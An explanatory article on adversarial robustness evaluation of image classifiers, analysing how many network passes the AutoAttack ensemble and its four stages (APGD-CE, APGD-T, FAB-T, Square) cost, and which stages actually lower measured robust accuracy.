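# The compute cost of adversarial attack ensembles, and single attacks as an alternative, in robustness evaluation

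## What an attack measures, and why evaluators run several

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to mislead it. Most of what researchers know about measuring it comes from image classifiers, neural networks that sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. An *adversarial example* is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the model gets it wrong. The change is often too small for a person to notice. An *attack* is an algorithm that searches for such changes, and a *defence* is a way of building or training the model that is meant to make the search fail.

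Evaluators test a defence by attacking it, because random testing takes less computation but misses rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of showing the failure, whereas an adversary would search for it. A directed search can take thousands of passes through the network for a single image, and evaluators usually run several different searches on the same images, which multiplies the computation.

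### Threat models and robust accuracy

A claim of robustness is testable only if the defenders state a *threat model*, which specifies the attacker's assumed capabilities, knowledge and goals.

Evaluators usually define an attacker's capabilities by a norm, which measures the size of a change, and a maximum size $\varepsilon$. The most studied case uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with the $\ell_\infty$ norm and $\varepsilon = 8/255$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single colour value, so on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the attacker may change all 3,072 values in an image by up to 8 each. Researchers pick limits small enough that the correct label should stay the same. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers rarely face such a limit, but argue that a model that fails within it will almost certainly fail under more realistic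 conditions.

A *white-box* attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters, and can therefore compute gradients. A *black-box* attacker sees at most the model's outputs. Robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones, so evaluators normally assume the white-box case. They may still use black-box algorithms, since a white-box attacker can run those too.

An attack can aim for any wrong answer (*untargeted*) or a particular one (*targeted*). Trying the wrong classes one at a time can work better in practice than a single untargeted run, as Carlini and colleagues point out, even though untargeted attacks are easier in theory. This is because lowering the correct class's score and raising a chosen wrong class's score are different searches.

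Attacks also differ in what they optimise. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024), which compares more than 100 attack implementations, separates *fixed-size* attacks, which look for the worst error within a given $\varepsilon$, from *minimum-norm* attacks, which look for the smallest change that causes an error. Evaluators can use a minimum-norm result at any $\varepsilon$. If the smallest change the attack finds for an image is 5/255, the model fails on that image at 8/255 but, as far as that attack shows, passes at 4/255.

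*Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every change the threat model allows. Images it misclassifies without any attack count as failures. Nobody can compute this share exactly for networks of useful size. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no efficient general method is known. Evaluators instead report robust accuracy as the share of images the model still classifies correctly after the attacks they ran.

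### Projected gradient descent

The basic white-box attack is *projected gradient descent*, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard tool both for testing networks and for training them. Starting from the original image, or more often from a random point within the limit, it repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

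Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $y$ is its correct label and $\theta$ is the network's parameters, which stay fixed. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. It is usually the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each colour value in the image, the rate at which the loss would change if that value rose. The sign function keeps only whether each rate is positive or negative, and the step size $\alpha$ sets how far each value moves. The projection $\Pi$ moves any value outside the limit to the nearest permitted one.

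With $\alpha = 2/255$ and a start at the original image, a colour value whose gradient stays positive rises by 2 levels at each step and reaches the limit of 8 after four steps. The projection then cancels any further rise. Despite its name, projected gradient descent increases the loss, which is equivalent to descending the negated loss.

Each step needs a forward pass through the network to compute the output and a backward pass to compute the gradient. Cinà and colleagues count each forward or backward pass as one *query*. This is a fairer measure of compute than the number of iterations, since some attacks make many more passes per iteration than others.

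Mądry and colleagues hoped that PGD might be the only attack an evaluator needed. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would find much worse errors than PGD, and called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. They acknowledged that their restarts might have missed isolated points with much higher loss. The conjecture has held up fairly well for networks trained by their own method, but it failed badly for many other defences.

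### What a failed attack leaves open

If PGD changes the network's answer, it has found an adversarial example for that image, which anyone can check with one forward pass. If PGD fails, either the image has no adversarial example within the limit or PGD missed one, and the failure doesn't show which. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) explains that one working attack is enough to refute a defence, while its defenders would have to show that no attack can work.

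Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure. A better attack can lower it, and no attack can raise it.

Papers use "lower bound" for different quantities. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) defines evaluation as the search for a model's "lower bound of robustness", meaning the lowest accuracy to which any attack could bring the model. This is the true robust accuracy, and their attack, like every other, gives an upper bound on it. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) states that any attack gives a lower bound on risk, the model's expected loss on the worst permitted inputs. Risk goes up as accuracy goes down, so the two statements agree.

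Lower bounds on robust accuracy come from *certified* methods, which prove for some share of the images that no permitted change alters the network's answer. These bounds are usually far below the accuracy measured under attack, though occasionally the two nearly meet. One network that reads handwritten digits has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and it scored 93.96% against the strongest set of attacks applied to it in 2020, so the true figure lies between the two. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, evaluators mostly have only the upper bound that attacks provide.

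### Gradient masking

PGD follows gradients to find adversarial examples, so it depends on those gradients being useful. *Gradient masking* is a property of some defences that makes gradients useless to an attacker without making the model robust. Adversarial examples still exist, but following the gradient no longer leads to them.

Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference that their inventors had presented as robust to white-box attackers. Seven depended on masked gradients. New attacks designed around the masking broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

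One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. Because the encoding rises in jumps and is flat in between, it has no useful gradient. Its inventors built an attack for such inputs and trained a network on the adversarial examples it produced. The network kept 80% accuracy against that same attack at $\varepsilon = 0.031$, or about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues replaced the jumps with a smooth ramp in the backward pass only, and accuracy fell to 30%. Ordinary training on PGD examples, without the encoding, gave about 50%, so the encoding had made the network easier to fool even though it raised the measured accuracy.

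Adversarial examples made on a different network and transferred to this one had already cut its accuracy to 67%. This was a warning sign, because an attacker with less information should not do better than one with more.

Uesato and colleagues reached similar results the same year with attacks that estimate the gradient from the model's outputs alone. Two defences had scored 75% in the original style of test. Under these attacks, one fell below 10% and the other fell to zero. Uesato and colleagues call the gap between a model's true risk and the risk measured by a given attack the model's "obscurity" to that attack.

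Masking can also come from rounding. When a network gives almost all its probability to the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves PGD no direction to step in. Multiplying all the network's raw outputs by a large constant produces this effect without changing its predictions. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this effect in a CIFAR-10 network with 81.30% accuracy on unaltered images. An improved PGD using the cross-entropy loss lowered accuracy only to 79.67%, while their full set of attacks lowered it to 40.22%.

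### Counting an image as robust only if it survives everything

Different attacks fail for different reasons, so evaluators run several on the same images and count the model as failing on an image if any attack succeeds. An example with five images and two invented attacks shows the effect of combining their results.

| Image | After attack A | After attack B | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | correct | wrong |
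| 2 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 3 | correct | wrong | wrong |
| 4 | correct | correct | correct |
| 5 | correct | correct | correct |
| Robust accuracy | 60% | 60% | 40% |

Either attack alone gives 60%, and an evaluator who reported the better of the two would report 60% as well. Taking the worst result image by image gives 40%. In symbols, let $c(a,x)$ be 1 if the model is still right about image $x$ after attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. Then, over $n$ images,

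$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_x \min_a c(a,x) \;\le\; \min_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_x c(a,x)$$

The left side is the union of the attacks and the right side is the best single attack. The gap between them depends on how many of the same images the attacks succeed on. If A and B had succeeded on the same two images, accuracy under the union would have stayed at 60%. It would have dropped to 20% if they had shared none. This is why Carlini and colleagues see little use in running near-identical attacks, such as PGD and an older method that differs from it mainly in lacking a random start.

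Evaluators can apply the same logic on a smaller scale by restarting one attack and keeping the worst outcome for each image. For example, *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) scores small classifiers of clothing images by the worst of three PGD runs per image.

On real defences, the gain from combining attacks varies a great deal. Against one CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's tests, a minimum-norm attack left 29.10% robust accuracy and a targeted version of PGD left 29.73%, but four attacks together left 26.93%. For a network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues, the best single attack left 44.28% and the four together left 44.04%. That small gain would hardly justify the extra computation if evaluators knew in advance which attack would be best, but with a new defence they do not.

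### The re-evaluation of 2020

Those four attacks make up *AutoAttack*, which Croce and Hein published in 2020 as an ensemble with fixed settings that need no tuning for each defence. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, most of them from leading conferences. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one of the 49 classifiers that involve no randomness. It lowered the reported accuracy by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them, and by more than 30 for 8 of those 13. It also lowered the accuracy of seven out of nine randomised classifiers by more than 10 points.

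For the exception, the network's inventors had reported 52.81%, and AutoAttack found 52.84%. They had tested it with a variant of PGD that used 200 iterations and 180 restarts, or up to 36,000 steps for each image that resisted the attack. A single kind of attack could therefore match the ensemble on that network, but Croce and Hein judged that it took far more computation than AutoAttack.

They offered AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest attack. An *adaptive* attack, which an evaluator designs for one defence, can reduce a model's measured accuracy further. AutoAttack nevertheless became the standard. Croce and colleagues built the public leaderboard RobustBench on it, and *VanillaBench* (2026) uses that leaderboard's AutoAttack scores for 98 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255.

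A real attacker can keep going after the standard test stops. Athalye and colleagues reject any artificial cap on the attacker's computing power, because a model is no more robust if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one. Carlini and colleagues add that few plausible attackers could compute 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000, and advise evaluators to check that doubling the number of steps finds no additional adversarial examples.

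Computing budgets limit how thoroughly evaluators can test a model. With limited computing resources, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ran three attacks on a quarter of the CIFAR images, and its scores were about half a point above the leaderboard's. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) used AutoAttack on 1,024 images per model. By contrast, *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stronger single attack and tested models on a million images. These differences raise the question of how much attacking is needed before a robust accuracy can be trusted, and which evaluators have the compute for it.

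## How the cost of an attack ensemble adds up

AutoAttack's default settings limit how many times each of its four attacks can pass an image through the network. The number of images each attack processes depends on the defence, because AutoAttack stops working on an image once one attack has changed the network's prediction. The stronger the defence, the closer a test comes to using all the passes the settings allow.

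### The four stages

AutoAttack always runs its attacks in the same order, starting with APGD-CE, which is Auto-PGD (APGD) with the cross-entropy loss. Croce and Hein designed APGD to adjust its own step size because PGD with a fixed step size tends to stop making progress after a few iterations. APGD begins with steps of $2\varepsilon$, enough to cross the whole permitted range at once, and has eight checkpoints over 100 iterations. At each checkpoint, if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last one raised the loss, or if the highest loss so far has stopped rising, APGD halves the step size and resumes from the best image it has found.

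These reviews need no extra passes, because the forward pass used to compute each gradient also gives the loss. Each iteration therefore takes two queries, as in ordinary PGD. By default, APGD-CE runs once for 100 iterations, or about 200 queries per image.

APGD's checkpoint schedule depends on the number of iterations the evaluator sets at the start. With a larger budget, APGD explores for longer, and the loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher. Stopping a 100-iteration run at 50 therefore differs from running the attack with a budget of 50.

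APGD-T, the next attack, repeats this procedure nine times, each time aiming at a different wrong class. It picks the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the unaltered image, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them. It also uses a different loss, the targeted *difference of logits ratio*. Logits are the network's raw outputs, before it converts them into probabilities. If $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class, $z_t$ that of the target, and $z_{(1)} \ge z_{(2)} \ge \dots$ are all the logits in descending order, the loss is

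$$L_t = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\right)}$$

The loss rises as the target class's logit increases relative to the correct class's. Multiplying every logit by the same constant does not change the loss, so scaling up the outputs masks the gradient of cross-entropy but not of this loss. Nine runs of 100 iterations, with two queries per iteration, take 1,800 queries.

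FAB-T is the targeted form of Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), a minimum-norm attack. At each iteration, FAB approximates the network around the current image by a linear function, which makes the boundary between two classes flat. It then moves the image towards the nearest point on that boundary and pulls the result back towards the original image.

The untargeted form of FAB considers the boundaries with all other classes at once, so it needs a gradient for every class at every iteration. That is feasible with ten classes but not with ImageNet's 1,000. Croce and Hein therefore chose the targeted form, FAB-T, with nine targets and 100 iterations per target, so that the compute does not grow with the number of classes. They give the number of passes per iteration only for APGD, but later measurements imply about three for FAB-T, probably a forward and a backward pass to locate the boundary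 and another forward pass to test the new image. The total is therefore about 2,700 queries.

The last attack, Square, uses no gradients. It repeatedly changes the colours inside a randomly placed square of the image and keeps each change that brings the network closer to an error. The squares shrink as the search goes on. Each attempt takes one forward pass, and the limit is 5,000 attempts. Croce and Hein took the shrinking schedule from a version with 10,000 attempts and did not compress it, so the search ends halfway through the schedule.

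| Stage | Runs × iterations | Passes per iteration | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 1 × 100 | 2 | 200 |
| APGD-T | 9 × 100 | 2 | 1,800 |
| FAB-T | 9 × 100 | about 3 | about 2,700 |
| Square | 1 × 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 |
| All four | 6,900 iterations | | about 9,700 |

These settings apply to the $\ell_\infty$ norm and to the $\ell_2$ norm, which measures the straight-line distance between two images. For the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of all the changes, AutoAttack runs APGD-CE up to five times and gives APGD-T five targets instead of nine. Each of these two attacks then takes up to 1,000 queries, so the total is again about 9,700. Networks that behave randomly need a different version, which averages 20 gradients at every APGD step.

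### Steps, gradients and queries

Papers count AutoAttack's compute in several ways, so their figures are not directly comparable. Xie and colleagues state that AutoAttack requires 4,900 attack steps, but its default settings add up to 6,900 iterations.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Composite Adversarial Attacks*, counted only gradient evaluations. Their search for strong attack sequences that needed little compute penalised each sequence for its total number of steps, reasoning that one step usually computes one gradient. A strict count of gradients gives 1,900 evaluations for an image that survives all of AutoAttack: 100 for APGD-CE and 900 each for APGD-T and FAB-T. That count leaves out Square's 5,000 forward passes, which make up half of all the passes, whereas a count of queries includes them.

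### Dropping images between stages

AutoAttack first classifies the unaltered images and drops those that the network gets wrong. After each attack, it also drops the images on which that attack succeeded and regroups the rest into full batches for the next one. Dropping images doesn't change the final score, but it means that in a standard run, later attacks are never tried on images that an earlier one broke. To report a separate score for each attack, Croce and Hein had to run every attack on the whole set.

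The average cost per image is therefore a weighted sum. Let $s_k$ be the share of images still standing when stage $k$ begins, and $q_k$ the number of queries the stage spends on each of them. Then

$$C = \sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k\, q_k$$

This has a simple approximation. Most networks that evaluators test classify the large majority of unaltered images correctly, so $s_1$ is close to 1. On most defences, APGD-CE also breaks nearly all the images that any of the four attacks will break. The share left for the other three stages is then close to the final robust accuracy $r$, which gives

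$$C \approx 200 + (1{,}800 + 2{,}700 + 5{,}000)\,r = 200 + 9{,}500\,r$$

This is a calculation from the default settings and not a published result, so it needs checking against measured counts.

### Measured counts

*Less Is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) ran AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and recorded the average number of queries per image after each stage. For a small network (PreActResNet-18, with 58.6% robust accuracy at 8/255), the running totals were 186, 1,260, 2,859 and 5,792. The table below splits these totals into stages and compares each with the share of images still correctly classified multiplied by the stage's full number of queries per image.

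| Stage | Images standing at the start | Calculated queries | Measured queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | nearly all | 200 | 186 |
| APGD-T | 61.2% | 1,102 | 1,074 |
| FAB-T | 58.6% | 1,582 | 1,599 |
| Square | 58.6% | 2,930 | 2,933 |
| Total | | 5,814 | 5,792 |

The short formula gives 5,767, which is within half a percent of the measured total. The count for APGD-CE is slightly below 200 because AutoAttack skips images that the network already gets wrong. The count for APGD-T is also slightly low, probably because it skips an image's remaining targets once one of them has worked. The agreement for FAB-T is weak evidence for the formula, because the figure of three passes per iteration was derived from these same measurements. Spreading 1,599 queries over 58.6% of the images gives about 2,730 each, or three for each of 900 iterations. Two larger networks in the same study give almost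 the same figure. The total for this network stayed between 5,789 and 5,799 in all four combinations of using or not using random starting points and averaged gradients.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader check by listing AutoAttack's query counts for 30 networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet. These are some of its results for the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

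| Robust accuracy | $200 + 9{,}500\,r$ | Measured queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0% | 200 | 192 |
| 27.7% | 2,832 | 2,794 |
| 37.6% | 3,772 | 3,822 |
| 51.0% | 5,045 | 5,074 |
| 67.8% | 6,641 | 6,687 |

The formula is within 1.5% of the measured count for each of the 27 networks, out of 30, that had nonzero robust accuracy. The other three used between 183 and 195 queries. The formula also works for the other norms. The highest count under $\ell_2$ was 7,566 queries at 77.1% robust accuracy, where the formula gives 7,525. The highest under $\ell_1$ was 5,179 at 52.0%, where it gives 5,140.

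The formula is less accurate when robust accuracy is close to zero and the network misclassifies many unaltered images. Under $\ell_2$, one ImageNet network with 1.4% robust accuracy took 266 queries instead of the expected 333. ImageNet networks tend to misclassify more unaltered images, so APGD-CE has fewer to process. One in Croce and Hein's tests classified only 63.4% of the unaltered images correctly, which would reduce the first stage to about 127 queries.

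The formula's error is larger when a defence masks gradients. Melis and colleagues tested one such defence, on which the three gradient-based attacks reduced accuracy to 24.4% and Square reduced it further to 13.5%. The formula gives 1,483 queries from the final accuracy, but the measured count was 1,818. The final accuracy understates how many images the earlier stages passed on. Using the actual share of images at the start of each stage gives about 2,720, which is far too high, mainly because Square used only 551 queries per image. Part of the shortfall arises because Square can stop as soon as it succeeds. But the 13.5% of images that survived should have needed 675 queries on their own, so something else must also have lowered the count. The formula is therefore only a rough guide for defences of this kind.

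### Robust networks cost the most to test

Each percentage point of robust accuracy adds 95 queries per image. A network that fails on every image takes about 200 queries per image, while the network at 67.8% takes 35 times as many. At 67.8%, the images on which no attack succeeds account for about 6,580 of the 6,640 queries that the formula gives, or 99%. Evaluators cannot skip these images, because they do not know in advance which ones will survive.

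Testing has therefore come to require more compute as defences have improved. The network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method keeps 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack and should take about 4,380 queries per image to test. The most robust CIFAR-10 network that Xie and colleagues tested keeps 71.10% and should take about 6,950, or 59% more.

Evaluators also cannot set the cost in advance, because it depends on $r$. Scionis and colleagues point out that evaluators cannot scale AutoAttack down to a rough evaluation when they have little computing power, or up to a more thorough one when they have plenty.

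AutoAttack also tests only one value of $\varepsilon$ at a time. To see how accuracy falls as $\varepsilon$ grows, Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten values for each network and norm. The runs at small $\varepsilon$ take the most queries, because the attacks fail on more images. If nine of the ten runs left 90%, 80% and so on down to 10% of the images correctly classified, those nine would take about 44,600 queries per image.

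### From queries to hours

The query count measures how often an attack uses the network, but not how long each use takes. Melis and colleagues ran all their tests on one NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card, so their times show how much running time depends on the network. The last column of this table scales their figures from 1,000 images to the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000.

| Network | Robust accuracy | Queries per image | Seconds for 1,000 images | Hours for 10,000 images |
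|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 58.6% | 5,792 | 548 | 1.5 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 67.8% | 6,683 | 2,449 | 6.8 |
| XCiT-L12 | 58.1% | 5,755 | 6,046 | 16.8 |

PreActResNet-18 and XCiT-L12 needed almost the same number of queries, but XCiT-L12 took 11 times as long because each pass through it is slower. Query counts are therefore useful for comparing attacks on one network, and they do not depend on the hardware. An evaluator planning a test also has to know how long each pass takes.

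Even on a single network, an attack's share of the queries can differ from its share of the running time, because forward and backward passes take different amounts of time. Square uses only forward passes. On PreActResNet-18, it accounted for 51% of the queries but 44% of the time, and each of its queries took about 26% less time than one of APGD-T's. On the other two networks, which are larger, the difference per query was only about 9%, so counting all passes alike overstates Square's share of the time only slightly.

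Whether AutoAttack takes a lot of compute depends on the comparison. Croce and Hein judged its compute requirements manageable and similar to what the original papers had used on average. The most thorough of the PGD tests mentioned earlier takes up to 36,000 steps per image, or 72,000 queries for an image that survives, which is more than seven times AutoAttack's maximum. Four years after Croce and Hein, Xie and colleagues objected that AutoAttack often takes longer to run than the model took to train, which makes it impractical in many cases.

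In one paper's test on Swin-B, an ImageNet network, AutoAttack took 22,328 seconds (6.2 hours) on what appears to be a random sample of 10,000 images. The test used an NVIDIA RTX 3090 card and batches of 32 images. The paper's own attack, a single run of 100 steps, took 718 seconds (12 minutes), so AutoAttack took 31 times as long.

The measured ratio of 31 is higher than the query counts suggest. AutoAttack left Swin-B with 16.54% robust accuracy on these images, so it should have needed about 1,770 queries per image. A 100-step attack needs about 200, so AutoAttack should have taken only about nine times as much compute. If every image had stayed in through all four stages, AutoAttack would have needed 9,700 queries per image, a ratio of 48. The published timings do not show why the measured ratio falls between these two. The formula gives a ratio of about 31 for a network with 63% robust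 accuracy, so the saving that Xie and colleagues measured would be plausible for a strong CIFAR-10 defence but is surprisingly large for Swin-B.

The timings still show why Xie and colleagues did not run AutoAttack on their full set of a million images. At the speed they measured, Swin-B alone would have taken 26 days. If the other four networks they were testing had been equally slow, all five would have taken 129 days on one card. Their own estimate was several months. At the same rate, the 100-step attack would take about 20 hours per network, or a little over four days for all five.

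## What each added attack finds

An extra attack lowers measured robust accuracy only if it breaks images that all the earlier attacks failed to break, so its success rate when run alone is a poor predictor of how much it will lower that accuracy.

### Diminishing returns

Let $S_a$ be the set of images on which attack $a$ succeeds. An ensemble $A$ breaks every image that lies in at least one of these sets, so its success rate over $n$ images is

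$$F(A) = \frac{1}{n}\left|\bigcup_{a \in A} S_a\right|$$

Mathematicians call this a *coverage function*. If images that the network gets wrong without any attack count as successes, robust accuracy is $1 - F(A)$. Adding an attack $b$ raises $F$ by the share of images that $b$ breaks and no attack in $A$ does. A larger ensemble leaves fewer such images, so if $B$ contains all the attacks in $A$ and possibly more,

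$$F(A \cup \{b\}) - F(A) \;\ge\; F(B \cup \{b\}) - F(B)$$

This property is called *submodularity*, or diminishing returns. A small invented example has eight images and three attacks.

| Attack | Images it breaks | New images if it runs first | New images if it runs after P |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 | |
| Q | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 5 | 1 |
| R | 1, 7, 8 | 3 | 2 |

R is the weakest attack on its own, but it adds the most images when run after P. The gains also depend on the order. If Q ran first, it would add five images and P only one, so an attack that adds nothing at the end of a sequence may still be strong. The gains also don't have to shrink from one stage to the next. In the order P, Q, R, Q adds one image and R then adds two.

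Xie and colleagues' tests show the same effect on a real defence, a CIFAR-10 model that mixes two classifiers. They started with their own single attack and measured how much further other attacks lowered robust accuracy. FAB lowered it by 0.27 percentage points when run second and not at all when run seventeenth. A targeted APGD attack lowered it by 0.52 points when run second and by 0.08 when run fifteenth.

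Different kinds of attack can also make up for each other's weaknesses because, as Croce and Hein point out, some attacks fail badly on particular networks. In their tests of four attacks, APGD-CE fell short of the best attack on a given network by up to 89 points, Square by up to 70 and FAB-T by up to 59. APGD-T was always within 12 points of the best.

### AutoAttack stage by stage

Melis and colleagues counted AutoAttack's queries on 1,000 images as part of an ablation study, which switches parts of a system on and off to see what each contributes. Three of their four networks were ordinary robust networks, trained on adversarial examples. The fourth was a *k-winners-take-all* (k-WTA) network, which masks gradients by keeping only the largest values in a layer and setting the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which values are kept, so the loss changes abruptly and its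 gradient is of little use to an attacker.

They ran the first attack alone, then the first two, the first three and all four. They repeated each run with and without random starting points, with and without averaging gradients over random transformations, and under two norms, for a total of 32 configurations per ordinary network. They tested the k-WTA network only under $\ell_\infty$, for a total of 16.

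The table gives the share of images that each network got wrong under $\ell_\infty$, without random starts or averaging.

| Network | APGD-CE | + APGD-T | + FAB-T | + Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 28.6% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 32.2% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 38.8% | 41.4% | 41.4% | 41.4% |
| XCiT-L12 | 40.3% | 41.8% | 41.9% | 41.9% |
| k-WTA | 64.3% | 75.6% | 75.6% | 86.5% |

APGD-T added between 1.1 and 3.9 points on the ordinary networks across all the settings. FAB-T and Square then added almost nothing. In 24 complete runs on these networks, FAB-T broke one more image in each of five runs and Square broke one more in a single run, although together they more than quadrupled the number of queries.

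On the k-WTA network, Square added 9.6 to 10.9 points, depending on the settings. Random starts and averaging could not replace it, since the three gradient-based attacks reached only 75.6% to 76.7% whichever of these Melis and colleagues used. FAB-T added nothing here either. Croce and Hein found a similar pattern on a k-WTA network in 2020, when FAB-T alone broke no images, APGD-T left 32.34% robust accuracy and Square left 20.44%.

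Melis and colleagues conclude that evaluators should run only the two APGD attacks on standard robust models and keep the full ensemble for cases where they suspect gradient masking. They note that they tested few models and only one dataset. Sample size also matters, because if Square could break 0.3% of images, a run on 1,000 images would still have about a 5% chance of finding none.

Croce and Hein's earlier results give less support for dropping the later attacks. FAB-T was the strongest single attack on five of the 28 deterministic CIFAR-10 networks they tested under $\ell_\infty$. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Square was best or tied for best on all nine networks. Against the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, both APGD attacks left 90.57% robust accuracy and Square left 88.56%. That network came from ordinary adversarial training, so an evaluator who used Square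 only on suspicious defences would probably have overstated its robustness by about two percentage points.

### Seventeen attacks in a row

Xie and colleagues instead kept adding attacks. They ran their own attack on the top ten CIFAR-10 models on the RobustBench leaderboard, then added 16 more in sequence. Most of the 16 combine one of three search procedures (PGD, APGD and targeted APGD) with one of several loss functions. The last attack in the sequence was FAB.

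The full set of 17 attacks gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on all ten models. On nine of them, the difference was between 0.07 and 0.18 percentage points. On the tenth, a defence that mixes two classifiers, it was 0.99 points, from 68.06% to 67.07%.

On the nine models with small differences, the first four added attacks caused most of the drop in robust accuracy, lowering it by 0.13 points on average. The remaining twelve lowered it by another 0.03 points, or about three images in 10,000. The drop was less concentrated for the mixed defence. The first four additions lowered its accuracy by 0.85 points and the other twelve by a further 0.51, so no small group of these attacks found nearly all of its weak points.

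Near-duplicate attacks added the least. As a second attack, PGD with the cross-entropy loss lowered accuracy by at most 0.03 points on any of the ten models, whereas targeted APGD lowered it by 0.05 to 0.52 points. Xie and colleagues suggest that targeted APGD explores the directions most distinct from those of their own attack. Some of the total gain may also come from repetition, since many of the attacks start from random points and another try at the same image can succeed by luck.

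For ordinary robust models, the cascade suggests that AutoAttack's scores are close to the limit of what known gradient-based attacks can find. All 17 attacks use gradients, so the cascade provides no evidence about Square, which is gradient-free. If one of the ten models had masked its gradients thoroughly, all 17 might have failed on the same images.

### Waste or insurance

The argument for dropping the later attacks, FAB-T and Square, is based on averages over ordinary networks, where they use most of the queries but change the score by at most 0.2 points. An evaluator ranking a hundred such networks could better use that compute to test more images or more networks.

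The reason to keep the later attacks is that they substantially lower the measured robustness of a few defences. Stopping after APGD-T would have overstated the k-WTA network's robust accuracy by about 11 points. If one defence in a hundred behaved like this, dropping Square would raise the average score by only about 0.1 points, but that one defence would look much more robust than it is.

Croce and colleagues built a warning for such defences into AutoAttack, which appears whenever Square lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks. When they described the leaderboard, it held more than 120 evaluations, and only a k-WTA model carried the warning. But the leaderboard excludes networks whose gradients are generally zero, networks that behave randomly and networks that run an optimisation loop for each prediction, because such designs often obstruct attacks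 without adding much robustness. Masking is therefore probably more common among newly proposed defences than on the leaderboard.

A classifier's design sometimes suggests that it masks gradients. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* proposes a classifier whose predictions depend on an abrupt choice between classes. Its author expected this to obstruct gradients, so he or she kept Square in the evaluation. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024), by contrast, describes strong masking in networks that are differentiable throughout and have none of the components that usually cause it. The architecture alone would have given an evaluator little reason to suspect masking.

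Square is only a partial safeguard, however. On the k-WTA model that triggered the warning, AutoAttack left 18.50% robust accuracy, but when Croce and colleagues ran Square from 30 random starts instead of one, the figure fell to 7.40%. The standard ensemble had shown that the defence was weak but overstated its robustness by at least 11 percentage points. AutoAttack's version for networks that behave randomly omits Square and contains only gradient-based attacks. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* reports that this version can fail when gradients are masked.

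### Cheap tests for gradient masking

Melis and colleagues' advice depends on evaluators being able to suspect masking before they pay for the full ensemble. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, offer one way to do so. Their test takes 10 images and makes 100 copies of each with tiny random changes, at most 0.001 in $\ell_2$ distance. If $L_0$ is the loss on the original image and $L_i$ the loss on copy $i$, the test computes

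$$V = \min\left(\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\left|\frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0}\right|,\; 1\right)$$

and raises an alarm if $V$ is at least 10% for any of the images. A loss that moves this much over such a short distance gives an attacker no stable direction to follow. The test needs about 1,000 forward passes in all, whereas Square can use 5,000 on a single image. It raised the alarm on all 10 images for a k-WTA network and on none for a network that had undergone ordinary adversarial training.

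The alarm can also lead to a better fix than running Square. On 100 images, the two untargeted APGD attacks left the k-WTA network with 35% and 28% robust accuracy. When Pintor and colleagues averaged PGD's gradients over 2,000 noisy copies of each image and made two smaller fixes, accuracy fell to 9%.

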